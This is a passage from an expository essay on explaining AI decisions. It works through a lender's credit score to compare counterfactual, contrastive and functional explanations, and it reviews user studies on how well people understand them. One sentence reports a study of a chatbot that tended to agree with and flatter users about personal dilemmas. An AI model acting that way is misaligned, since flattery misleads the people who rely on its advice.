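Barocas and colleagues also object to measuring effort by the spread of the data. A year in a job might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two would give the same person different explanations. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. Suppose the refused applicant's record consists of 60 payments, 48 of them on time. Reaching 82.5% takes nine more payments in a row on time, and reaching 90% takes sixty. The distance measure treats the second improvement as four times the first, but it takes nearly seven times as many payments. The effort also varies between people and depends on the rest of their lives. For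 example, someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in their current one to satisfy a lender.

Three further assumptions concern the model. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant may meet the old target but fail under the new rule. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that binds the lender even if the model changes. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target would be worse off. The invented formula avoids this problem because more history always raises the score. Finally, lenders set interest rates as well as deciding whether to approve a loan. A borrower who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may never find out what a cheaper one would have required, and the lender has a financial reason to explain only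 the expensive one.

Giving only the easiest change as a counterfactual can hide the main reason for a refusal. American credit law has long required lenders to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, usually no more than four. Official guidance suggests finding them by comparing the applicant with the average applicant, or with those who were only just approved. These reasons may be things that nobody can change, but they show people what counted against them, which matters if they suspect discrimination. A counterfactual instead shows what might work next time. It can involve different features from the principal reasons, and Barocas and colleagues fear that counterfactuals alone could persuade people that a decision was under their control when it was not. A maker can reduce this risk by giving both kinds of explanation.

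Fitting the advice to the person is harder. To know which change is easiest for each applicant, the lender would have to ask about health, family and plans, and few people want their lender to know all that. The lender could instead offer many counterfactuals and let applicants choose, but this gradually reveals the model. Four of the changes in the table lead to a score of exactly 50, and anyone who knows that the score is a weighted sum can work out the lender's whole approval rule from any three of them. A public body might welcome this, but a company that wants to keep its formula secret will offer fewer counterfactuals and choose which ones applicants see. Barocas and colleagues suggest giving lenders a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations.

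### Whether contrast explains enough

Bao and Zeng see advantages in contrastive explanation because it requires no change to the model and users don't have to understand the whole system. They also raise three objections to it.

Critics object first that contrast leaves the model unexplained. Two models can give the same answer for the same reasons in one case and still work differently, and someone who knows only "why not B" cannot judge whether either is robust or fair. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. They deliberately left the model's internal logic out of counterfactuals, because even their small law school network had 941 weights, and they thought people could understand a decision, contest it or change their prospects without knowing that logic. That is mostly right for an applicant but not for an auditor, and Wachter and colleagues say that large-scale statistical analysis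 is a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

Bao and Zeng's second objection is that users have to judge the explanation and feel pressure to accept it, while designers keep the model closed and avoid responsibility for it. Bao and Zeng offer no evidence that users feel this pressure, but the wording of counterfactuals makes the worry reasonable. "If you had fewer loans" directs attention to the applicant's conduct and away from the lender's decision to deduct 6 points for each loan. However, a lender can use counterfactuals and still answer for its rules. If it treats its counterfactual as a promise and justifies the rule when challenged, it takes on more responsibility than a lender that publishes a formula and leaves applicants to work out the rest.

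The third objection is that contrast leads to relativism, because each comparison gives its own correct answer and no criterion can rank them. Making the foil clear answers part of this objection. "Your four open loans" is a good answer to "why not approve me?" and a wrong answer to "why my neighbour and not me?", but these are different questions, so their answers don't conflict. Every counterfactual can also be checked by entering the changed data into the model and seeing whether the output changes. But the table lists five correct answers to the same question, and no fact about the model makes one of them best. The maker can rank them by distance, by number of changes or by burden on the applicant, and each criterion will give a different order. Bao and Zeng are right that the criterion has to come from outside the model. The lender can find one by asking what the applicant wants to do.

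A letter to an applicant who wants to reapply soon might say: "We refused your application because you scored 30 and we approve at 50. The score depends on your payment record, your open loans and the length of your credit history. With one open loan instead of four and six years of history instead of five, you would have scored 50. This assumes that your payment record stays at 80% and that closing the loans does not shorten your history, so please check with us before you close any. If you meet these figures within eighteen months, we will approve you even if our formula has changed."

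## What people learn from contrastive explanations

The letter to the refused applicant is accurate, but the applicant may still learn little from it. Researchers measure tested understanding by giving people explanations and then asking questions with right answers, such as what the system will decide in a new case. They often also record perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand, along with ratings of satisfaction and trust. Researchers have published more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals but tried few of them on people, so the evidence comes from a small number of experiments.

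### Predicting what a system will decide

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people on an app that judges whether drivers are over the legal alcohol limit. They simulated the app with a standard formula that uses five features: units drunk, drinking time, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty. Participants first judged 40 drivers, and after each answer they saw the app's verdict and an explanation. They then judged 40 new drivers without feedback.

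Three groups read different explanations. One group read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, which named the same feature but gave no alternative, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
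|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None (control) | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's output significantly better than the control group, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But the gain was small, about two more correct answers in every 40. The causal group scored between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

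People who saw counterfactuals gave higher ratings for satisfaction and trust than people who saw causal explanations, even though the two groups predicted the app about equally well. However, neither rating was significantly higher than in the control group, so the experiment does not show that people like counterfactuals better than no explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal explanations disappointed people because they added no new information, whereas a counterfactual supplies an alternative value.

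Between the first 40 drivers and the second 40, participants improved on questions about gender and stomach fullness, which each have two possible values, but not on questions about units, weight or drinking time. This pattern was the same whichever explanation they read, so the improvement seems to come from practice with simple features and not from the explanations.

*User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports two more, with 136 and 211 people. It concludes overall that counterfactuals improve understanding, are slightly better than causal explanations, and are the kind people prefer.

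Most adults already have ideas about drinking and driving, so they can partly predict such an app without learning anything about it. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, separated prior knowledge from learning in four experiments with 731 people. Some participants used the alcohol app, and others used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app had the same underlying cases under unfamiliar labels, such as pH in place of units of alcohol. Participants read 16 decisions with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then judged 16 new cases. This time the counterfactuals gave no exact values. For example, one counterfactual was that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and the matching causal explanation was that she was under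 it because she drank few.

In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but they predicted the app's output no better with them and were equally confident in their predictions. Both groups did better on alcohol (66% correct) than on chemicals (56%), where guessing would give 50%. No group went without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much either kind taught people.

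The last two experiments reversed every verdict and gave wrong explanations to match. People's predictions now matched the alcohol app's verdicts only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the chemical app's verdicts 52% of the time. Celar and Byrne conclude that people who knew the subject predicted the verdicts a sensible app would give, instead of the ones this app had been giving. Part of the 66% in the first experiment therefore probably came from knowledge of alcohol rather than understanding of the app. A lender would face the same problem if it tested its clerks, because an experienced clerk could predict many refusals without understanding the formula.

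Celar and Byrne argue that a counterfactual makes readers think about two possibilities from the start, the real case and the alternative, while a causal explanation initially brings only the real case to mind. That could make a counterfactual feel richer, and so more helpful, even though it doesn't improve people's predictions. As Páez's objection to contrastive explanations implies, a single alternative is little help in predicting new cases.

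### Making decisions with and without the system

Users often have to make their own decisions instead of predicting the system's. In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked people to imagine that each new case described themselves, and to say whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Counterfactuals did help with these decisions, in that people who had read them agreed with the app's verdicts more often than people who had read causal explanations.

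Although counterfactuals had an overall advantage, they worked better only in cases where driving or handling the chemical was safe. Causal explanations worked better when it was unsafe. Celar and Byrne point out that the better explanation in both situations was the one that mentioned the bad outcome, which was "he would have been over the limit if" for a safe driver and "he was over the limit because" for an unsafe one. Counterfactuals led by more than five percentage points in eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did so in six. The researchers had excluded people with strong views against any drinking and driving, or against ever handling unfamiliar chemicals, so the result may not hold for the most cautious users.

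A loan refusal is a bad outcome, so this experiment gives the lender no reason to drop the causal explanation ("because your four open loans took 24 points off your score") and keep only the counterfactual. But the experiment was about personal safety, and nobody has shown the same pattern for loans.

Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model. Each person received one of four treatments: no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would have led the model to value it at €50,000 less. The experiment had three parts:

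- For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges came significantly closer than the control group.
- For another 20 houses, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the price the model would give. No group did significantly better than another on either.
- For 30 more houses, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or to do it themselves, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning a gift card. The group with ranges chose the model more often than the control group did. This difference disappeared for houses with three of the ten features hidden.

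Röber and colleagues count the first result as better understanding of the model, but participants could see the model's price when they answered, so they could have become more accurate just by moving their estimates towards that price. The second part is a better test of understanding because participants had to work out the model's price themselves, and the explanations made no detectable difference there. The experiment shows that ranges increased reliance (acting on a system's output), but not that they improved understanding.

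More reliance was probably useful in this case, since people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so they can't say whether ranges would also lead people to rely on an inaccurate model. Their claim that ranges are better than the other explanations is too strong, because the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly.

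People learned more when the contrast addressed a mistake they were likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's choices, and used the second to supply the foil.

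One character, Natalie, is 62 and inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that Pilates would do more for her flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates, including its intensity and group setting. Participants completed five tasks alone, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The table shows how they did on the last five, adjusted for how they did on the first five, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

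| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a likely human choice than from one-sided explanations, but the gain was only eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. They also learned more than people shown a random foil, though that difference fell just short of significance. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because even a random exercise usually suited the character in some way, so the random foils were not bad. The participant's own choice should have been the most relevant foil, but its advantage over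 a one-sided explanation was not significant. People shown this foil also felt less competent and less free, perhaps because the AI kept criticising answers they had already given.

Contrastive explanations did not make people better at spotting bad advice. When the AI's choice was wrong, though, the foil was even worse, so participants were comparing two wrong answers. The study measured what people learned about exercise, not about the AI, and tested them minutes after the lesson. Buçinca and colleagues expect their method to help most where there are several options to choose from. When the only options are approval and refusal, the foil is always the other option, which is easy to guess.

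### What people like

In the exercise study, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap for the language model GPT-4. Its 28 participants predicted how the model would answer altered versions of a question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy changed by between −2 and +6 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had altered the question. These explanations were not necessarily contrastive, so the gap between confidence and understanding isn't limited to contrastive explanations.

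Developers who don't test explanations on people usually use automatic measures to compare them, such as how few features a counterfactual changes and how small the changes are. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compares seven such measures with people's opinions. The researchers generated counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and detect heart disease. They had 167 people rate 85 of these for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction. About 24 people rated each counterfactual.

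Of the seven measures, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating across all 85 counterfactuals (r = 0.307), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The trust score compares the counterfactual's distance from real cases of its new class with its distance from cases of the nearest other class. Despite its name, it does not measure users' trust. The other six measures, including the number and size of the changes, all had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

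Some correlations were stronger within a single dataset but did not carry over to the others. In the mushroom data, four measures had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings, and in the obesity data, three had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52. One measure, the diversity of the changed features, was in both groups, but its correlation was negative for mushrooms and positive for obesity. In the heart disease data, no correlation was significant. Most of the statistical models that combined measures predicted ratings worse than guessing the average every time.

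With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so weaker ones may exist. The results are still enough to show that developers can't use these measures as a substitute for asking people. Nobody in the study had to predict or decide anything, so even a measure that matched the ratings perfectly would only show what people like.

The mismatch may arise partly because the same change is easy for one person and hard for another. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a two-day study in which 41 people judged counterfactuals for realistic credit applications. The results supported estimating how hard each change is separately for each person.

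People's preferences also depend on whether the explanation uses the right foil. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that choose actions according to programmed beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get into a kitchen for coffee. A full explanation of why it took the card contains six factors, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out of her office. If the question is why it took its own card instead of borrowing one, only two factors remain, that it had a card and that its program ranked using that card above borrowing. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents, contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same length once full explanations exceeded ten factors.

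Winikoff then showed people three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones. Their median ratings, out of 5, were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people who read nothing. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce confidence.

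When participants saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In one situation where they preferred the full version, the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation gave the reason for not throwing the pancake instead, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff thinks most readers had probably not thought of throwing it. He asked people to rate their own understanding but didn't test it, so his results concern only what they liked and believed.

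### Mistaking the model for the world

A counterfactual can also teach people something false. Readers may assume that the changed features are the most important ones, or that a change that affects the model's output would have the same effect in the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, studied the second mistake. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors without any mention of AI. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse.

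People with high salaries are more likely to rent penthouses, but renting one does not raise anyone's salary. Tešić and Hahn therefore asked both whether people with each factor tend to earn more and whether Tom should adopt it to earn more. Compared with the prediction alone, counterfactuals did not significantly change answers to the first question, but they made people more willing to recommend the action. The effect appeared for factors that people would normally consider irrelevant or a result of being rich, such as office plants and expensive haircuts. It was not significant for an advanced degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

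A second experiment with 271 people found the same result and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that neither the factors nor the explanations show what causes a higher salary. With the note, people who read counterfactuals were no more willing to recommend the actions than people who saw only the prediction. The AI and its explanations were invented, and participants gave advice about a fictional friend, so the study doesn't show how often people act on this mistake in their own lives.

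The AI only predicts the salary that Tom's employer sets, but the lender's score decides whether the applicant gets a loan, so closing three loans and waiting a year would bring approval. Closing them might not make the applicant better at repaying, though, because people with many loans may miss payments for some other reason, such as an unstable income. An applicant who used emergency savings to close the loans could even become more likely to miss a payment. The lender could adapt the note: "These figures show how we score applications. They are not advice on managing your money."

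### What a designer can do with these results

A designer should first consider how many explanations each user will see. Participants in the prediction experiments read 16 to 40 explained cases before being tested on new ones. A clerk might see that many in a few days, but a refused applicant gets one letter. If reading 40 counterfactuals helps people get about two more predictions right out of 40, one letter is unlikely to teach an applicant how the formula works. Applicants can still learn from the letter what to do next, and the lender can check whether they have by asking what they would have to change.

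The exercise study suggests a more ambitious approach for clerks. The lender could ask them to predict the results of past applications, then write explanations that address their most common mistake. If clerks tend to overrate a good payment record, an explanation might read: "Many clerks expect this applicant to pass, because 95% of payments were on time. But four open loans take off 24 points, and with five years of history the score is only 42." The lender would need to collect clerks' wrong guesses, which most methods for generating counterfactuals don't use.

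The lender can find the right foil by asking applicants what result they expected and why. It should also keep the plain reason for the refusal in the letter, because causal explanations helped people predict what the system would do about as well as counterfactuals did.

Describing changes in simple categories may also help. "At most one open loan" is probably easier to remember than "82.5% of payments on time", and the 2024 thesis proposes methods for generating counterfactuals that refer to categories. But people in the alcohol experiment did better on simple features even without explanations, so it does not show that people would also do better if a complicated feature were reworded.

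Popularity still matters when an explanation is meant as advice, because advice only helps people who follow it. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose scoring such explanations by the average gain per person, counting zero for anyone who doesn't follow the advice. Suppose 60 of every 100 refused applicants follow a simple letter and half of those get a loan, while only 20 follow a more exact letter and all of them get one. If every loan is worth the same, the simple letter does more good, with 30 loans against 20. But it also leaves 30 people who followed the advice and were refused again, and the lender would have to count the harm to them as well.

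## How to explain what a system is for and how well it works

A contrastive letter explains why the lender refused the applicant and what might change the decision. It doesn't explain what the lender uses the score for or whether the score works well for that purpose, both of which a functional explanation has to cover.

### Purposes and mechanisms

An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected its power source to a buzzer. It also beeps to wake its owner. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld call understanding the first fact mechanistic and understanding the second functional. Transparent explanations aim at mechanistic understanding. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that both kinds consist at least partly in knowing what depends on what, but that the dependencies are different.

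A comparison by William James illustrates functional explanation. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if something blocks the way they stay pressed against it. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it. Romeo's destination is fixed and his path can vary, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they arrive depends on accidents. A functional explanation describes behaviour like Romeo's, so it can stay true when the mechanism changes. For example, the owner of an alarm clock can rely on it without knowing whether it works electronically or pneumatically. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people also think about self-driving cars in this way.

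Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that a functional explanation is shorthand for an ordinary causal one. On their account, explaining the clock's beep by its later effect doesn't get causes backwards, since it means that someone designed the clock to beep for that effect. In an experiment they describe, people accepted a functional explanation of a feature only if they also agreed that the thing probably wouldn't have had the feature without the effect. The same test applies to the lender's claim that its score is there to pick out people who repay. The claim is wrong if the lender would keep the score even after it stopped predicting repayment, perhaps because it is cheap to run.

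Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld are confident that functional and mechanistic understanding are about different things, but less sure that they relate the mind to the world in different ways. They suspect that they do partly because a mechanism is just a fact, while a function involves a standard of success and a point of view. A fawn's spots are good camouflage for the fawn but a nuisance for the mountain lion. This matters a good deal for AI, because a credit-scoring system that rarely approves bad borrowers may be a success for the lender and a failure for the people it wrongly turns away.

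### Whether to start with the purpose

Most people think an explanation should begin with what a thing is for. McCarthy and Keil (2022), in *A Right Way to Explain?*, asked 160 adults whether a teacher explaining a machine or body part should start with its function or with how it works, and a clear majority chose function. Another 320 adults each rated a single explanation, and they gave higher ratings to those that put function first. This seems to be partly because people prefer to describe the whole before its parts. The preference for function disappeared when the choice was between how the whole thing works and what one part is for, and people wanted the mechanism first when the alternative was what a part of a part is for.

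The preferred order doesn't seem to help anyone learn. In *Strong but wrong*, McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024) taught adults about unfamiliar things, such as a laser welder and a fish's swim bladder, then asked three multiple-choice questions about function and three about mechanism. In one experiment, 96 people received either both kinds of information, in one order or the other, or no lesson. In another, 80 people received only one kind. Guessing would give an average score of 0.75 out of 3.

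| Lesson | Function questions correct (out of 3) | Mechanism questions correct (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Both, in either order | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| Function only | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| Mechanism only | 2.13 | 2.34 |

The order in which people read about function and mechanism made no significant difference to either score. If anything, people who read about the mechanism first did slightly better on the mechanism questions. Function was easier to learn than mechanism. People who had learned about only one could work out some of the other, though the pictures that came with the lessons may have helped.

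A maker can therefore put the purpose first, because readers expect it, but should spend more effort on explaining the mechanism. The functional explanation should still be included, because readers can't always infer it from the mechanism. They can get some idea of what a welder does from a diagram of one, but they can't tell from the lender's formula how often its predictions come true. They may not notice that this information is missing. *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types* (McCarthy, Courtney and Keil, 2024) found that adults assumed that someone who knows how a thing works is also likely to know what it is for, more than they assumed the reverse. An applicant could easily assume that a lender that can recite its formula must also know how well it works.

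### A trial of the lender's score

The lender normally learns only whether the people it approves repay. It can't count its wrong refusals, because the people it refuses never get a loan to repay. Suppose it runs a trial in which it scores 1,000 applicants but lends to all of them regardless of score.

| | Repaid | Did not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would have approved | 665 | 35 | 700 |
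| Model would have refused | 135 | 165 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model was right about the 665 and the 165, or 830 out of 1,000. The lender could truthfully announce that its score is right 83% of the time and that 95% of the people it approves repay. Both figures are reassuring, but neither shows that 135 of the 300 people the model would have refused (45%) repaid their loans, which is what matters to someone who has been refused.

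Even for the lender, the 83% is a poor measure of how well the model works. Since 800 of the 1,000 repaid, a rule that approved everyone would have been right 80% of the time. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which only 1% of cases are positive and a rule that never predicts a positive is 99% accurate. One remedy is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for each true outcome. The lender's model correctly classified 83.1% of those who repaid and 82.5% of those who didn't, so its balanced accuracy is about 83%. Approving everyone would be right for all of the first group and none of the second, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

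The model is very useful to the lender. Suppose each repaid loan earns €200 and each unpaid one loses €1,000. Lending to everyone would lose €40,000, while lending only to the 700 would earn €98,000. The difference of three percentage points in accuracy does not show how large this benefit is. These amounts also give the lender a sound business reason to refuse all 300, even though it knows that 135 of them would have repaid.

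In radiology, *Is a score enough?* (2025) recommends showing doctors, alongside any AI score, how often a positive result at that score is wrong and how often a negative one is. If approval counts as the positive result, the lender's equivalent figures are the 5% of approved applicants who don't repay and the 45% of refused applicants who would. The 45% is an average over all refused applicants, and one who scored 30 is probably a worse risk than one who scored 49, so with enough data the lender should give separate figures for different score ranges.

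### What to put in a functional explanation

With the trial complete, the lender can write its explanation in five steps.

1. State the goal and who set it. "Our credit department uses this score to avoid lending to people who won't repay." This tells readers whose point of view the rest takes.

2. Give the measure of success, with something to compare it to. *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022) advises data scientists to offer a range of comparisons whenever they present a model's performance to experts in other subjects. Counts are easier for many readers than percentages: "Of every 100 people we approve, 95 repay. Of every 100 we refuse, 45 would have repaid. If we lent to everyone, 80 in 100 would repay."

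3. Say where the figures come from and when they hold. "We tested the score on 1,000 people who applied for small loans last year, with the bar at 50." If the lender moves the bar, every figure changes except the 80. The figures may also fail for larger loans or in a recession, which is Páez's reason for thinking that a record of past accuracy is not enough in high-stakes uses.

4. Name the known exceptions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 had recently moved from abroad, and that the model would have refused 40 of them, of whom 32 repaid. The formula makes this likely, because a newcomer with 90% of payments on time, two open loans and one year of history scores only 42. The lender should write: "The score often underrates people who are new to the country."

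5. Explain what happens when the system is wrong. Once the trial ends, the lender will again have no way of noticing a wrong refusal, so it depends on applicants to object. "If you think we have misjudged you, a clerk will look at your application without using the score, and can approve it."

Applicants can't learn from this explanation why the lender refused them in particular, so it should accompany the contrastive letter rather than replace it. The fourth step takes the most work because the maker has to look for groups that the model serves badly. Forty people is a small number, and the lender should say so if it quotes the 32.

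### Model cards and system cards

Makers of AI models already publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, performance, biases and limitations. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which found that developers tend to fill in the details of training and neglect the evaluations. A card filled in this way is closer to a transparent explanation than to a functional one.

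System cards are longer documents that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their major language models. They report tests of what the model can do and how it behaves when people try to misuse it. A general-purpose model has no single goal to measure it against, so a reader who wants to use it for summarising medical letters, for example, has to find the closest test and guess how well the result applies to that use. The lender's five steps work best for a system with one job. For a language model, whoever builds a product on it can often follow them better than the company that trained it.

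These documents are written mostly for specialists, and researchers have tried to make them easier to read. Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that gives a system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and contact details for reporting problems. They compared it with a wordier report on the same content, using two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. The 235 participants included 105 members of the public, who had to email the supermarket to either thank it for the system or ask it to remove the system, and give their reasons.

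Two of the researchers marked the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. The public's average mark rose from 1.91 out of 5 with the report to 2.92 with the card, and people using the card finished about a minute sooner. That is a large improvement, but the markers rewarded specific and varied arguments, and someone can repeat a risk from a card without understanding it. The researchers did not ask any questions with right or wrong answers about either system.

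Evidence for other designs is thinner. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents the same test records in one version for researchers and a simpler one for regulators and non-technical readers. The simpler version contains sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", which is a good way to report a gap. The design drew favourable comments in interviews. In a pilot study of *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred a redesigned card for quick comprehension in 58 of 62 comparisons, but a preference shows only perceived understanding.

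A more direct test concerns the confusion matrix, the kind of table that holds the lender's trial results. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) reports that Shen and colleagues interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to learn what non-experts find hard about these tables. Non-experts struggled with the general terminology and the layout. Bogucka and colleagues report that Shen's team significantly improved comprehension by putting the terms in context and using flow charts to show which way to read. The lender could draw a chart in which 1,000 applicants split into groups of 700 and 300, and each group splits again into people who repaid and people who didn't.

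### What people do with the figures

Even a reader who understands an accuracy figure may not use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. On their own, they answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly, and after seeing the system's answers, 49.8%. If the system was as accurate as usual on these questions, they would have scored far higher by copying its answers. When the answers came with explanations, participants got 48.8% right.

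In an earlier experiment on loan prediction, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain the system's accuracy. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but people still relied on the system too little, possibly because they overestimated their own ability to predict who would repay. A clerk who reads "right 83% of the time" will compare it with their estimate of their own accuracy, which may be wrong. The lender could have its clerks judge some of the 1,000 trial applications and then tell them how accurate they were.

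Telling people about a system's limits has had small effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a system that estimates whether a skin mark is cancerous. Everyone received an accuracy figure. One group also saw a confident prediction, an unconfident one, and a demonstration that slightly blurring or rotating a picture could greatly change the result. This group judged 15 cases differently from people who had seen no examples. Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limitations affects how closely people's trust matches the system's performance. But the group did not differ significantly from people who had seen the same kinds of examples without the demonstration, so the demonstration may not have caused the difference.

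Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the system's actual performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Much of the 31% may come from how they measured the gap. Performance differed between the sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. People's judgements did not clearly improve over the 15 cases, but they never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

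Warnings can make people more alert to AI errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of people warned that the AI could be wrong reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. The two groups' estimates of how often it erred, 24.4% and 20.5%, did not differ significantly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to agree with users about their personal dilemmas. A label that only identified it as AI changed nothing. Labels that described the flattery or its effects lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

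*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) summarises older research which found that telling people a system is accurate can make them rely on it more, up to a point, but that seeing it give correct answers has a stronger effect. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which both stated and observed accuracy influenced trust more than the confidence score attached to each prediction. Stating the system's accuracy is therefore worthwhile, but clerks will probably learn more from practising on past applications whose outcomes the lender can show them. Applicants can't practise like this, and the fifth step, what to do if the system is wrong, may be more useful to them than any accuracy figure.

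There is much less evidence about statements of purpose. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing a language model as a companion changes what people believe about its mind. So when makers describe a system's purpose, they may also change what users believe about how it works inside.

### Whether a stated function can mislead

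Bao and Zeng like functional explanation for much the same reasons as Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. Users need little technical knowledge, and what they learn remains true when details of the mechanism change. Bao and Zeng's objections largely arise from these same features.

They argue first that a stated function may have no connection with what drives the outputs, in which case the user has constructed an understanding that could be deceptive. In the lender's trial, 55% of the people the model would have refused failed to repay, compared with 5% of those it would have approved. This rules out the worst case, in which the score is unrelated to repayment. But the trial would have given the same result if length of credit history were mainly a stand-in for age, which an applicant might consider unfair and a court might consider unlawful. Evidence that a system works doesn't show how it works,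 so anyone who needs to know how also needs a transparent explanation.

Bao and Zeng also object that functional explanations describe normal operation and treat exceptions as a black box. The lender's announcement did this, and would never have mentioned the newcomers. Listing known exceptions helps, but only with those that somebody has looked for. If the lender doesn't record who has recently moved from abroad, even an honest list will omit the newcomers.

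The hardest objection to answer is that the maker chooses what counts as the function. If the goal is to lend to people who repay, the model succeeds with 95% of those it approves. If the goal is profit, it turns a loss of €40,000 into a gain of €98,000. If the goal is to lend to everyone who would repay, it wrongly rejects 135 of the 800 who would. All three descriptions fit the same trial, and a lender will naturally prefer the first. It needs a goal to run the business, but it doesn't have to impose that goal on readers. If it publishes the four counts from the trial along with its own summary, an applicant's adviser or a regulator can work out how well the model serves a different goal.

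## How to show users the inside of a system

The lender's trial measured only how well the score works. To explain how the score is calculated, the lender has to show people at least part of the formula.

### How much to disclose

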